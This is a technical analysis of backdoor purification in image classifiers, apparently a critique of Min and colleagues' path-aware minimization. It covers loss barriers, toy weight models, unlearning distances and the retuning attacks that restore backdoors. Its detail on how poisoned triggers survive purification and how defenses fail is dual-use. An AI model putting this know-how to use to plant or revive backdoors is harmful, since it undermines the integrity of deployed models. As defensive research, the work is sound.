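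Min and colleagues could learn little from the barrier's height, as their own scores show. For a ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the mean backdoor error over the four attacks is 0.9% for the backdoored models and between 97.0% and 99.3% for the purified ones, including those from exact purification. The peak of each averaged curve can't be lower than its purified endpoint or higher than 100%, so by the first formula every barrier must lie between 48 and 51 points, regardless of the error of the networks in between. I-BAU gets practically the same barrier as exact purification, even though its models relearn the backdoor almost completely and the exactly purified ones hardly relearn it.

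The methods differ in where on the line the switch happens. With the methods that Min and colleagues describe as producing a high barrier along the path, including their own path-aware minimization, the backdoor error stays high over more of the line.

### Separate basins, close together

Min and colleagues conclude that backdoored and purified models "reside in two distinct loss basins", but also that the ordinary purified models are "still close to the backdoored model" along the path. These conclusions seem contradictory at first because we tend to picture separate basins as two valleys with a ridge between them.

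Both statements can be true because the models are in the same basin on clean images and in separate basins only on triggered images. Two models can be near each other even if the boundary where the trigger stops working lies between them.

Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin for a given loss as a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) where the loss is nearly constant and just outside of which the loss is higher. Under this stricter definition, "two distinct basins" isn't quite right for the triggered images, because no single loss on those images is low for both groups of models. If the loss is the error against the attacker's label, the backdoored models are in a basin and the purified ones are on a high plateau, and if it is the error against the true label, the positions are reversed. The two groups are in separate regions in both cases.

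The results for lines between purified models need a similar correction. Min and colleagues infer from the lack of barriers that exact purification and the other defenses lead to the same basin. But both ends of each line have a backdoor error of 97% or more, and the error can't exceed 100%. The largest possible barrier, averaged over the attacks, is therefore between 1 and 2.2 points depending on the defense. Frankle and colleagues treat anything under 2 points as no barrier, so the test could hardly have found one. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would also have a backdoor error of about 90%, so a high value doesn't show that the averaged network is any good. To show that the models share a basin in the ordinary sense, one would have to measure the clean error along each line.

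### A model with two weights

Suppose a toy classifier has only two weights, a and b. It classifies clean images well whenever a is at least 1, and the trigger works whenever b exceeds 0.5. The backdoored model is W0 = (1, 1).

One defense lowers b to 0.4 and stops there because the trigger no longer works. A second defense continues until b is −2. Both purified models, (1, 0.4) and (1, −2), have an ASR of zero and perfect clean behavior, so the standard test gives them the same result.

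On the line from W0 to the first model, b equals 1 − 0.6t. It falls to 0.5 at t = 0.83, so the trigger works again after a sixth of the way back to W0. On the line to the second model, b equals 1 − 3t and falls to 0.5 at t = 0.17, so the trigger stays inactive for five sixths of the way back. An attacker has to raise b by 0.1 to restore the backdoor in the first model and by 2.5 in the second.

The toy model reproduces the main features of the experiments. The clean error is flat on both lines because a never changes. The backdoor error has a step but no hump, and its barrier by Frankle and colleagues' formula is 50 points in both cases. The line between the two purified models never enters the region where the trigger works, since b is at most 0.4 along it. W0 and (1, 0.4) are only 0.6 apart, but they are in different regions on triggered images.

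The flat clean line doesn't depend on that short distance. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximate formula for the barrier between two networks that branched from a common starting point. With d = W1 − W0, and H(W) for the curvature of the loss at W (its matrix of second derivatives), the barrier above the sloping line at position t is roughly

½ t(1 − t) · dᵀ [t H(W0) + (1 − t) H(W1)] d.

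At the midpoint this comes to hD²/8, where D is the length of d and h is the average curvature in that direction. A line of length 1 with curvature 0.1 and a line of length 10 with curvature 0.001 both have a barrier of 0.0125. In the toy model the clean loss has no curvature in the direction of b, so b could fall to −1,000 without creating a clean barrier. If the clean loss is flat along the line, the weights moved in directions that have little effect on it, but they could have moved any distance.

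The formula is reliable only when the networks are fairly close, because it omits terms that grow with the cube of the distance between them. It also omits the slope of the loss at the endpoints, so it suits pairs in which both networks are near a minimum. W0 and W1 are plausibly both near a minimum on clean images, but they can't both be near one on triggered images, which is another reason to examine the whole loss curve for triggered images.

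### The missing distances

In the toy model, an early return of the trigger goes with a purified model that is easy to convert back. But t is a fraction of a line, and the lines have different lengths. The distance from W1 back to the switch, measured along the line, is

(1 − t at the switch) × (distance between W0 and W1).

This gives 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.1 for the first purified model and 0.83 × 3 = 2.5 for the second. Without the length of the line, we can't tell from the position of the switch how much the weights would have to change. On a shorter line, from a backdoored model at (1, 0.6) to a purified one at (1, 0), the trigger would also return at t = 0.17, but the attacker would only have to raise b by 0.5 instead of 2.5.

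Knowing the distance alone wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a third defense starts from (1, 1) and ends at (4, 0.4), changing the model a great deal without affecting its clean accuracy.

| Purified model | Distance from W0 | Switch at t | Increase in b that restores the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| (1, −2) | 3.00 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| (4, 0.4) | 3.06 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

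The third model is as far from W0 as the second but as easy to convert back as the first, because most of its movement was in a weight unrelated to the trigger. Going back along the straight line would take a step of about 0.5, but the attacker can ignore a and raise b by 0.1. A real network has millions of weights and many more directions unrelated to the trigger, so the straight line may be much longer than the shortest path that restores the backdoor.

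Min and colleagues don't report the distance between W0 and W1 for any defense. The only weight norm in their paper is in the update rule of path-aware minimization, which takes a step of fixed length, between 0.4 and 0.9, from the current model towards W0. This length can't be converted into a position on the line, because a step of 0.5 would cover half of a line of length 1 but 1% of a line of length 50. "Insufficient deviation" in their argument therefore refers to a fraction of the line, and it remains open whether exact purification moves the weights further than I-BAU or FST do, or only in a better direction.

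Such distances are easy to compute, and Neyshabur and colleagues published them for transfer learning. Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights ended up 157 to 237 units from those weights, depending on the new task, while networks trained on the same tasks from random weights were 598 to 812 units from the ImageNet weights. On chest X-rays, two fine-tuned networks were 200 units apart with no barrier between them, while two networks trained from scratch were not much further apart, at 255 units, but had a clear barrier between them.

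## Does closeness in weight space explain the fast relearning?

Min and colleagues argue that purified models relearn quickly because ordinary purification stops near W0, so a few poisoned images are enough to take the model back. But the retuning scores fit other explanations too. A purified model might relearn quickly because it still contains the trigger detector, however far its weights have moved, or because it lies in a narrow dip in the loss surface and further training soon pushes it out. Exact purification might resist retuning only because it trains on the real trigger with the correct labels, in which case its position on the line is a by-product of that training.

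### Distance from the original weights

Min and colleagues don't report how far purification moves the weights, so the best evidence on distance comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular training images. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget 500 airplane images. They picked the most atypical airplanes, because a classifier recognizes typical ones whether or not it trained on them. A control network trained from scratch without the 500 images classified just under half of them correctly.

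After 100 epochs of unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the images it was supposed to remember, adding 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. They then measured accuracy on forgotten images held out of the fine-tuning. Several methods had reduced this accuracy to about 50%. Fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100%, even when it included no forgotten images, but left the control's accuracy unchanged.

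The recovery was a little weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on images the model had never seen. The retuning test also uses clean images from the original training set, which is another reason to run a control without poisoned images.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared resistance to relearning with the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and the unlearned weights. The methods whose models recovered fully had moved the weights least. Two methods that shrink the weights during fine-tuning had moved them further and resisted better. The researchers then designed two methods to increase the distance. *Weight Distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the remembered images, while *Weight Dist Reg* rewards distance in the training objective. These two moved the weights furthest and were the most resistant. A ResNet-18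 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.

The table compares Weight Distortion with *catastrophic forgetting*, which is fine-tuning on the remembered images with a penalty on large weights. Each cell gives accuracy (in percent) before and after ten epochs of relearning without any forgotten images.

| Method and epochs of unlearning | Test images | Forgotten images |
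|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 | 93.79 → 93.71 | 100 → 99.99 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 10 | 92.52 → 93.37 | 94.50 → 99.28 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 50 | 90.25 → 93.08 | 60.00 → 82.16 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 | 88.23 → 92.80 | 41.75 → 66.14 |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 84.49 → 90.14 | 43.50 → 61.07 |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 85.97 → 89.64 | 45.75 → 58.59 |

One epoch of training after adding the noise does slightly better than 100 epochs of catastrophic forgetting. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the distance deliberately. But adding noise to every weight also damages all of the network's features, including whatever the network had stored about the forgotten airplanes, and the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. So the distance may partly measure damage.

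The effect also isn't fully reliable, as Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on a ResNet-34 with the same settings. The method may have moved the weights too little in the larger network, or moving them may not have been enough.

Linear connectivity gave a similar prediction, but Siddiqui and colleagues judged it less reliable than distance. A barrier separated the original model from the models produced by the control and the moderately resistant methods, but there was none for SCRUB, one of the methods whose models recovered fully. Their judgment is based on twelve unlearning methods, none of which had to remove a backdoor.

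### Moving the weights without changing the network

Distance can be misleading because very different weights can define the same network. Take a small network that computes

2·ReLU(3x) + 5·ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each term is one hidden neuron. Listing the two neurons in the opposite order doesn't change the output, but it changes all four weights. The distance between the two versions is √(4² + 4² + 3² + 3²), or about 7.1. Training treats them identically, so the reordered version would relearn a backdoor exactly as fast as the original.

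Reordering can also create a barrier. Halfway between the two versions, both neurons have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, so the network computes 7·ReLU(x). For x = −1, the original gives 5 and the halfway network gives 0. A defense that reorders neurons could therefore put distance and a barrier between two models without removing anything.

Rescaling has a similar effect. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its term becomes 0.2·ReLU(30x). The network still computes the same function, but its weights are now about 27 units from where they started.

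These symmetries probably matter little for ordinary purification, which adjusts W0 gradually and is unlikely to reorder neurons. They matter more when a method rewards distance. ResNets contain batch normalization, which brings each unit's output to a standard scale, so multiplying the weights that feed a unit by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But a training step of a given size then changes the direction of those weights only a tenth as much. Such a network would relearn the backdoor slowly because it learns everything slowly. This can't fully explain the Weight Distortion result, because that network was still learning quickly in the one-epoch case, where its test accuracy rose by more than five points during relearning.

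### Shared features

Perhaps the important question is whether the purified model still uses the backdoored model's features, and straight-line connectivity is only a sign of this. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, give the most careful version of that idea. A model is *invariant* to a change in its input, such as a new background, if the change doesn't raise its loss:

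loss on the original images = average loss on the altered images.

Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same set of changes. A model that recognizes birds by their shape and one that recognizes them by the sky behind them may be equally accurate, but replacing the background would lower only the second model's accuracy.

To produce models with known differences, Lubana and colleagues added a 3-by-3 box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. The box is the same size as the patch in Min and colleagues' *BadNets* attack. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box. The researchers couldn't find a straight low-loss path between such a network and one trained without boxes, even after reordering the neurons to match, but they easily found a curved one. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, even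 after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar.

They then took a ResNet-18 trained with boxes on 60% of its images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. It scored 75.7% on images without a box, 98.4% when the box indicated the correct class and 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When the picture was replaced but the box was kept, the network still predicted the box's class 83.4% of the time. In a related experiment with longer fine-tuning, models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually remained connected to the original by a straight low-loss line and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on that line and the model stopped relying on the box.

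Models on a straight line of low clean error tend to share features, so if W0 and W1 lie on such a line, W1 probably still has the features that detect the backdoor trigger. This plausibly explains why plain fine-tuning fails, but the explanation works less well for the stronger methods.

Under the conjecture, a barrier between two models implies that they use different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier doesn't imply that they share mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that dissimilar models can be linearly connected. Exact purification also leaves the clean error almost flat along the line, yet the models it produces barely relearn the backdoor.

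This definition, like the definition of complete unlearning by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, depends only on a model's outputs. To explain why I-BAU's models relearn the backdoor and exactly purified ones don't, the account would have to cover features that a network keeps but doesn't use.

Lubana and colleagues did find a way to remove the reliance on boxes. Their *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT) minimizes

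loss on clean images + barrier term + (1/K) × invariance term,

where K is the number of classes. For the barrier term, CBFT picks a random network on the line between the current model and the original, usually near the middle, and pushes its loss on images with boxes towards 1. The invariance term brings the average internal features of each class with boxes closer to those of the same class without them. In the setting described above, CBFT scored 74.1% without a box, 71.5% with a correct box and 73.4% with a random one. With the picture replaced, it followed the box only 8.75% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

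Lubana and colleagues found that both the barrier term and the invariance term were important, so we can't attribute this result to the barrier alone. The invariance term uses images that contain the real cue, sorted by their correct class, which is close to the information that makes exact purification work.

Siddiqui and colleagues adapted CBFT to unlearning with a barrier term but, as they describe it, without the invariance term. On CIFAR-10, the adapted method created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights only a short way and gave little protection against relearning, so a barrier alone isn't enough there. On CIFAR-100, the same method resisted relearning well, which makes it hard to dismiss barriers altogether.

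### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they don't. Karim, Al Arafat and Rakin (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, report that backdoored models converge to sharper minima than clean ones, and propose to purify backdoored models by moving them to flatter minima. They warn that a naive search for flatter minima can lower clean accuracy, so their method adds penalties based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights.

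FT-SAM is also based on flatness. Its starting point is the sharpness-aware objective, which in its basic form is

min over W of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(W + ε) ].

The inner part finds the weight change ε, no larger than ρ, that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts W to keep that loss low. In practice, each training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

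*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced FT-SAM, compares it with plain fine-tuning on the Input-aware attack, whose trigger varies from image to image. Plain fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 68.5% to 67.0%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 1.5% with a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

The sharpness-aware objective evidently helps to suppress a backdoor, but it may do so by moving the weights further rather than by finding a flatter minimum. A backdoored model already fits clean images well, so plain fine-tuning starts with small gradients and may hardly move the weights. FT-SAM computes its gradients at a nearby point chosen for its higher loss, where they tend to be larger.

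To explain relearning, the argument must also assume that a few training steps would move a model out of a narrow minimum but not out of a wide, flat one. FT-SAM tests this assumption directly by seeking flat minima, and the assumption fails, because FT-SAM's models relearned the backdoor about as readily as those of the other ordinary defenses. Adding BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers to the sharpness-aware objective didn't prevent the backdoor from returning either.

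These results count against the explanation based on flatness on clean images, the only images FT-SAM uses. A model can be flat on clean images without being flat on triggered ones. In the toy model with two weights, where the trigger works once b exceeds 0.5, the purified model (1, 0.4) is perfectly flat in the direction of b on clean images, but its loss on triggered images changes sharply once b rises by more than 0.1. A model that stayed flat on triggered images for a long way towards W0 would resist relearning, but this kind of flatness means being far from the point where the backdoor returns, so the explanation becomes a version of the closeness explanation.

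Raw sharpness has the same weakness as raw distance. The loss (vw − 1)² has a minimum at v = w = 1 and another at v = 0.1, w = 10. The product vw is the same at both, but the curvature in the direction of v rises from 2 to 200.

### Learning the opposite rule

Exact purification may resist retuning because it teaches the network that the trigger doesn't matter. The few poisoned images in the retuning set would then have to undo this training as well as teach the attack. BTI-DBF's failure fits this account, because the method teaches the same rule with an imperfect copy of the trigger. Min and colleagues conclude that accurate supervision is crucial, though they also explain the results by distance along the path.

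The two explanations needn't conflict. The loss on a triggered image keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, long after the ASR has reached zero. In the toy model, training on real triggers therefore still pushes b lower after it reaches 0.4, towards −2. A method without access to the trigger lacks this pressure and can stop at 0.4. Correct labels would then determine the model's position, which would in turn cause its resistance.

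A model that resists retuning even though it was purified without the trigger would be evidence against the supervision account. Min and colleagues' tables contain a few candidates. They cover 111 combinations of an ordinary defense with an attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. In six of these, all on CIFAR-10, the ASR after retuning is below 30%.

| Defense and attack | Network and poisoning rate | ASR before → after retuning (%) | Never-poisoned model after retuning (%) |
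|---|---|---|---|
| ANP, Blended | ResNet-18, 1% | 0.29 → 0.82 | 2.77 |
| FT-SAM, LC | DenseNet-161, 5% | 2.52 → 12.23 | 4.44 |
| I-BAU, BadNets | ResNet-50, 5% | 1.23 → 17.94 | 4.10 |
| FT-SAM, LC | ResNet-50, 5% | 3.73 → 17.96 | 4.44 |
| I-BAU, LC | ResNet-50, 5% | 3.91 → 23.73 | 4.44 |
| BTI-DBF, Blended | DenseNet-161, 5% | 1.80 → 26.20 | 1.27 |

Some of these cases fit the supervision account. BTI-DBF may have reconstructed the *Blended* trigger unusually well on the DenseNet. I-BAU trains models to resist artificial image changes, and on the ResNet-50 those changes may have resembled the real triggers.

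Triggered images with correct labels don't seem to be necessary for resistance to relearning, although they may be how exact purification achieves it. ANP prunes neurons using only clean images, yet after retuning its model had a lower ASR than the never-poisoned one. The attack wasn't fragile, because the same test raised the ASR of the models purified with I-BAU and FST to 99.9%. FST's model had started at 0.00%, so the initial ASR didn't predict this difference. FT-SAM's two results are weaker evidence that resistance is possible without correctly labeled triggered images, because its models still relearned more than the clean ones did.

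ANP's success against *Blended* didn't hold at higher poisoning rates. After retuning, the ASR was 54.93% at 5% poisoning and 76.96% at 10%. One possible reason is that a network trained on fewer poisoned images confines the backdoor to fewer neurons, which pruning can remove completely. That would support the shared-feature explanation, but no measurement of those neurons confirms it.

If closeness explains relearning, the path curves should predict the exceptions. The trigger should stay inactive for most of the path from ANP's model back to W0, but return early on the path from FST's model. FT-SAM's curve for LC should fall much earlier on the ResNet-18, where the backdoor returned almost completely, than on the two larger networks. Min and colleagues plot curves for the separate attacks in all of these settings, but they don't discuss the exceptions or compare the curves with the individual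 retuning scores. Whether the curves predict the exceptions is therefore still an open question, which the researchers could answer without training another model.

A low score might also mean that too few poisoned images were used, especially for *Blended* and LC, where retuning used only one or two. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) suggests caution in reading such scores. Existing fine-tuning attacks with a few samples failed to restore classes that image classifiers had unlearned, but the paper argues that this didn't make the models safe. It introduces a different attack that exploits how the networks' features cluster.

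### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing experiments change several things at once. A better experiment would start from a single backdoored model and change them one at a time.

To separate supervision from position, researchers could fine-tune on real triggers with correct labels but stop as soon as the ASR approaches zero. If that model resists retuning even though the trigger returns early on the line to W0, supervision matters more than position. They could also take a model purified by FST, which never saw the trigger, and push it further in the direction in which it has already moved:

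W0 + s(W1 − W0), with s greater than 1.

In the toy model, setting s = 5 turns (1, 0.4) into (1, −2). This change adds no information about the trigger, so if resistance to relearning grows with s while clean accuracy holds, the model's position in weight space is enough to explain that resistance. Moving W1 the same distance in random directions would show whether the direction matters.

To test the shared-feature explanation, researchers who know the trigger could delete only the neurons in W1 that still respond to it. If the model then resists retuning even though its weights have hardly changed, those neurons were responsible for the fast relearning. To test flatness, researchers could train pairs of models that are equally far from the point where the backdoor returns but differ in sharpness, using a measure of sharpness that rescaling the weights doesn't change.

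Each model would need retuning with different numbers of poisoned images, and also with a trigger it has never seen. A model that is as slow to learn the new trigger as the original one may just be slow to learn anything.

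## Path-aware minimization

If purified models relearn their backdoors because purification stops too close to W0, a defense could keep training until the trigger stays inactive for some distance along the line back to W0. Min and colleagues built such a defense, *path-aware minimization* (PAM). Comparing PAM with BTI-DBF also tests their explanation. Both train on the same reconstructed triggers, and BTI-DBF's models relearn the backdoor almost completely, so if PAM's models resist retuning, better triggers can't be the reason.

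### The training step

PAM starts with BTI-DBF's trigger inversion, which trains a generator network to alter clean images so that they activate the backdoor. The defender keeps the correct labels on the altered images and mixes them with ordinary clean images.

Training starts at W = W0 and repeats four operations for each batch of images:

1. Compute the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, u = (W0 − W)/‖W0 − W‖. The division gives u a length of 1.
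2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to a probe at W + ρu.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the probe.
4. Return to W and use that gradient to update it.

The objective is

min over W of L(W + ρu),

where L is the average loss on clean and altered images, measured against their correct labels. For a small ρ, a first-order expansion gives

L(W + ρu) ≈ L(W) + ρ · uᵀ∇L(W).

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is ρ times the slope of the loss in the direction of W0. The loss on triggered images rises as the trigger starts to work, so the second term penalizes a model if a small move towards W0 would begin to revive the backdoor.

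The update treats u as fixed, although u turns as W moves, so it only approximates the gradient of this objective. If r is the distance between W and W0, the exact gradient keeps the part of the probe's gradient that lies along u and multiplies the rest by 1 − ρ/r. The difference is large only while r is small. When r is less than ρ, the exact gradient reverses the sign of the rest, so the simpler update is probably the better choice.

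The published algorithm starts with W equal to W0, which makes u zero divided by zero at the first step. Min and colleagues don't explain how their implementation handles this. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would make u zero and the first update an ordinary one. After that update u has a direction, but for a while W is still less than ρ away from W0, so the probe overshoots to the far side of the backdoored model. Min and colleagues describe the probe as a model between W and W0, but that is true only once W is more than ρ away from W0.

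### What the probe adds in the toy model

In the toy model with two weights, W0 is (1, 1) and the trigger works when b exceeds 0.5. Let the loss on triggered images be max(0, b − 0.5). At b = 0.4 both the loss and its gradient are zero, so ordinary training doesn't lower b any further. With ρ = 0.5 the probe is at b = 0.9, where the loss is 0.4 and its slope is 1, so PAM keeps lowering b until it reaches 0 and the probe reaches 0.5. An attacker must then raise b by 0.5 to restore the backdoor, rather than by the 0.1 needed from b = 0.4. For any ρ, PAM stops at b = 0.5 − ρ, which leaves a margin of ρ.

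The first-order expansion would miss this. Both of its terms are zero at b = 0.4, because the loss is flat there and starts to rise only at 0.5. PAM still has a gradient because the probe reaches the region where the trigger works.

PAM trains the probe without using the loss at W itself, then returns a model that lies ρ further from W0 than the probe does. In the toy model, the probe ends at b = 0.5, where ordinary training on the same loss would have stopped, and the finished model is at b = 0. So PAM resembles ordinary fine-tuning followed by a push of length ρ away from the backdoored model. This suggests a control that takes little compute and that Min and colleagues don't report, which is to push BTI-DBF's finished model ρ further along the line from W0 and retune it. If that model resisted relearning the backdoor as well as PAM's does, the push would be enough without training at the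 probe.

The margin equals ρ here only because all of the movement is in b. Suppose training had instead reached (4, 0.4), the model that is far from W0 but easy to convert back. The direction to W0 is then mostly along a, so a step of 0.5 raises b only to 0.498. The loss at the probe is zero, so PAM would stop, even though an attacker needs to raise b by only 0.1. PAM therefore protects part of the straight line to W0, and a retuning attack can take another route.

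### The difference from sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also uses the gradient at a nearby point, but it steps in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To first order, its objective is

L(W) + ρ‖∇L(W)‖,

so it penalizes the steepest slope at W, whichever way that slope points. PAM penalizes only the slope towards W0. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the purpose of SAM is to shrink the weights of backdoor-related neurons.

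The two methods start out almost the same. With plain gradient updates and a constant learning rate, W0 − W is proportional to the sum of all the gradients applied so far. After one update, u is therefore the direction of the first batch's gradient, the same direction SAM would have used for that batch. The directions later diverge because SAM's depends on the current batch, while PAM's depends on all the updates since W0. PAM also needs less computation. SAM computes one gradient to find its direction and another at the new point, while PAM computes one gradient and keeps a copy of W0.

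In the toy model at b = 0.4, SAM's usual approximation gets stuck because a gradient of zero has no direction. The loss of a real network is rarely exactly zero, but a similar problem can occur once the model classifies the altered images confidently. Those images then contribute little to the gradient, and the locally worst direction may depend more on a few difficult clean images.

Min and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by training with SAM on BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers. The table gives the ASR (in percent) before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

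| Attack | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with SAM | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.08 → 100 | 3.70 → 100 | 1.14 → 3.90 |
| Blended | 0.00 → 99.80 | 42.49 → 100 | 1.67 → 2.69 |
| SSBA | 2.46 → 68.57 | 7.84 → 94.12 | 1.24 → 3.31 |
| LC | 2.64 → 99.97 | 6.67 → 92.01 | 4.92 → 8.31 |

They conclude that the path between the purified and the backdoored model is what matters, but their control is weak. Adding SAM made BTI-DBF worse against all four attacks before any retuning, and with *Blended* it left an ASR of 42.49%, so there was no successful purification to test. The combination may have been badly tuned. It did suppress the backdoor for the other three attacks, but retuning brought the ASR back to 92% or more, which is some evidence that probing nearby in an arbitrary bad direction isn't enough. Stepping the same distance ρ in a random direction would have been a cleaner comparison.

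### Results on the retuning test

PAM performed much better than the ordinary defenses in every setting Min and colleagues tried. All entries below are mean ASRs in percent, and the last three columns give the ASR after retuning. The "best ordinary defense" is whichever of the other five defenses had the lowest mean ASR in that setting.

| Setting | PAM, before → after retuning | Exact purification | Never poisoned | Best ordinary defense |
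|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% poisoned | 1.64 → 1.89 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 2.24 → 4.55 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | 1.41 → 3.73 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% poisoned | 1.23 → 4.97 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% poisoned | 1.43 → 4.52 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 0.21 → 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 58.6 |
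| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 1.56 → 7.48 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 61.2 |

Min and colleagues write that PAM's mean ASR after retuning is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their tables show 4.55% in the main CIFAR-10 setting and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet. Only the second discrepancy matters. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA recovered to 14.26%, compared with 2.72% for the never-poisoned model, and BadNets recovered to 7.81%, compared with 0.76%. SSBA also reached 14.23% on the ResNet-50. In these cases, PAM's models still relearn the backdoor slightly more easily than a never-poisoned model does.

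These results are evidence against the idea that exact purification resists retuning only because it trains on the real trigger. PAM never uses the real trigger, yet its ASR after retuning stayed below 15% in all 25 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. PAM and BTI-DBF both train on BTI-DBF's reconstructions, but PAM's ASR after retuning was almost 88 points lower in the main CIFAR-10 setting.

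The probe may not explain all of that gap, because the two methods also differ in how they train. BTI-DBF follows its own published training procedure and runs until its loss converges, while PAM has its own training loop. Min and colleagues don't report the proper baseline, PAM with ρ = 0, which would keep the loop and the images and remove only the probe.

Compared with the backdoored model, PAM lowers clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 (to 92.68%), 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet. BTI-DBF's clean accuracy is within half a point of PAM's on all three datasets, so a defender who switched from BTI-DBF to PAM would lose little clean accuracy.

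Min and colleagues' tests of PAM and the other defenses used only one poisoned-image count for each attack, and PAM might do worse against an attacker who has more poisoned images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a range, retuning purified vision-language models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models purified with older defenses regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR of models purified with the paper's own defense rose much more slowly. Testing PAM over a similar range would show how much protection it adds.

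### Choosing ρ

Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.4 for every attack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they chose ρ according to the attack, using 0.9 for BadNets and LC and 0.5 for Blended and SSBA, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

The paper suggests choosing a ρ that keeps clean accuracy on held-out images above a threshold such as 92%. Its results for the *Blended* attack on CIFAR-10, given as percentages, show how this would work.

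| ρ | Clean accuracy after purification | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Every ρ up to 0.7 passes the 92% threshold, including 0.1, which leaves the model fairly easy to retune. The rule protects the defender only if the defender picks the largest ρ that passes. The threshold also has to depend on the network, since the backdoored DenseNet-161 starts at 89.6%.

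We should expect the drop of about two points between the smallest and the largest ρ if PAM trains the probe and returns a model ρ further on. The loss on clean images is also computed only at the probe, so the further the finished model lies from it, the less the training on clean images guarantees about the model the defender will use.

The ASR after retuning falls by almost three quarters as ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although Min and colleagues describe the results as relatively insensitive to ρ above 0.3. When ρ is 0.5 or higher, PAM's model is at least as hard to retune as one that was never poisoned.

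Even with the smallest ρ, 0.1, the ASR returned to only 33.29%, whereas BTI-DBF's model, trained on the same kind of reconstructed triggers, returned to 99.80%. Either a very short probe provides most of the benefit, or PAM's training loop helps for reasons unrelated to the probe. A run with ρ = 0 would also distinguish between these explanations.

### The path back to the backdoored model

The trigger stays inactive along most of the line from PAM's model to W0, much as it does after exact purification. Min and colleagues found this with different attacks, poisoning rates, networks and datasets, and they report that a larger ρ produces a higher barrier. They take this as further confirmation that distance along the path explains resistance to retuning.

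The confirmation is only partly independent, because PAM trains directly on a point on this line. The probe has to classify altered images correctly, so the trigger should fail there unless the reconstructions are poor. This explains some part of the curve, but how much depends on the length of the line, which is unreported.

Suppose the trigger returns at t = 0.2, as it does after exact purification, and that the protected stretch is no longer than ρ. That stretch, four fifths of the line, would then be between 0.5 and 0.9 units long, and the whole line between about 0.6 and 1.1. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, a distance of 1 means a typical weight has changed by only 0.0003. If the models are that close, PAM's path curve reflects little more than its training objective. If they are much further apart, the trigger fails over a far longer stretch than PAM trained on, which would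 be a more interesting finding.

Varying the step length ρ gave better evidence for the explanation. As Min and colleagues increased ρ, both the barrier and the resistance to retuning increased. The explanation predicts this result, and the experiment could have contradicted it. The result doesn't prove that the barrier causes the resistance, however, because a larger ρ also changes the gradients throughout training.

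### Trigger inversion and an independent test

PAM can only push a model away from behavior that its altered images activate. If BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger badly, the loss on those images may stay low all the way back to W0, which leaves PAM nothing to correct. PAM then only fine-tunes the model on clean and slightly altered images. The equivalent in the toy model would be computing the loss from a weight other than b.

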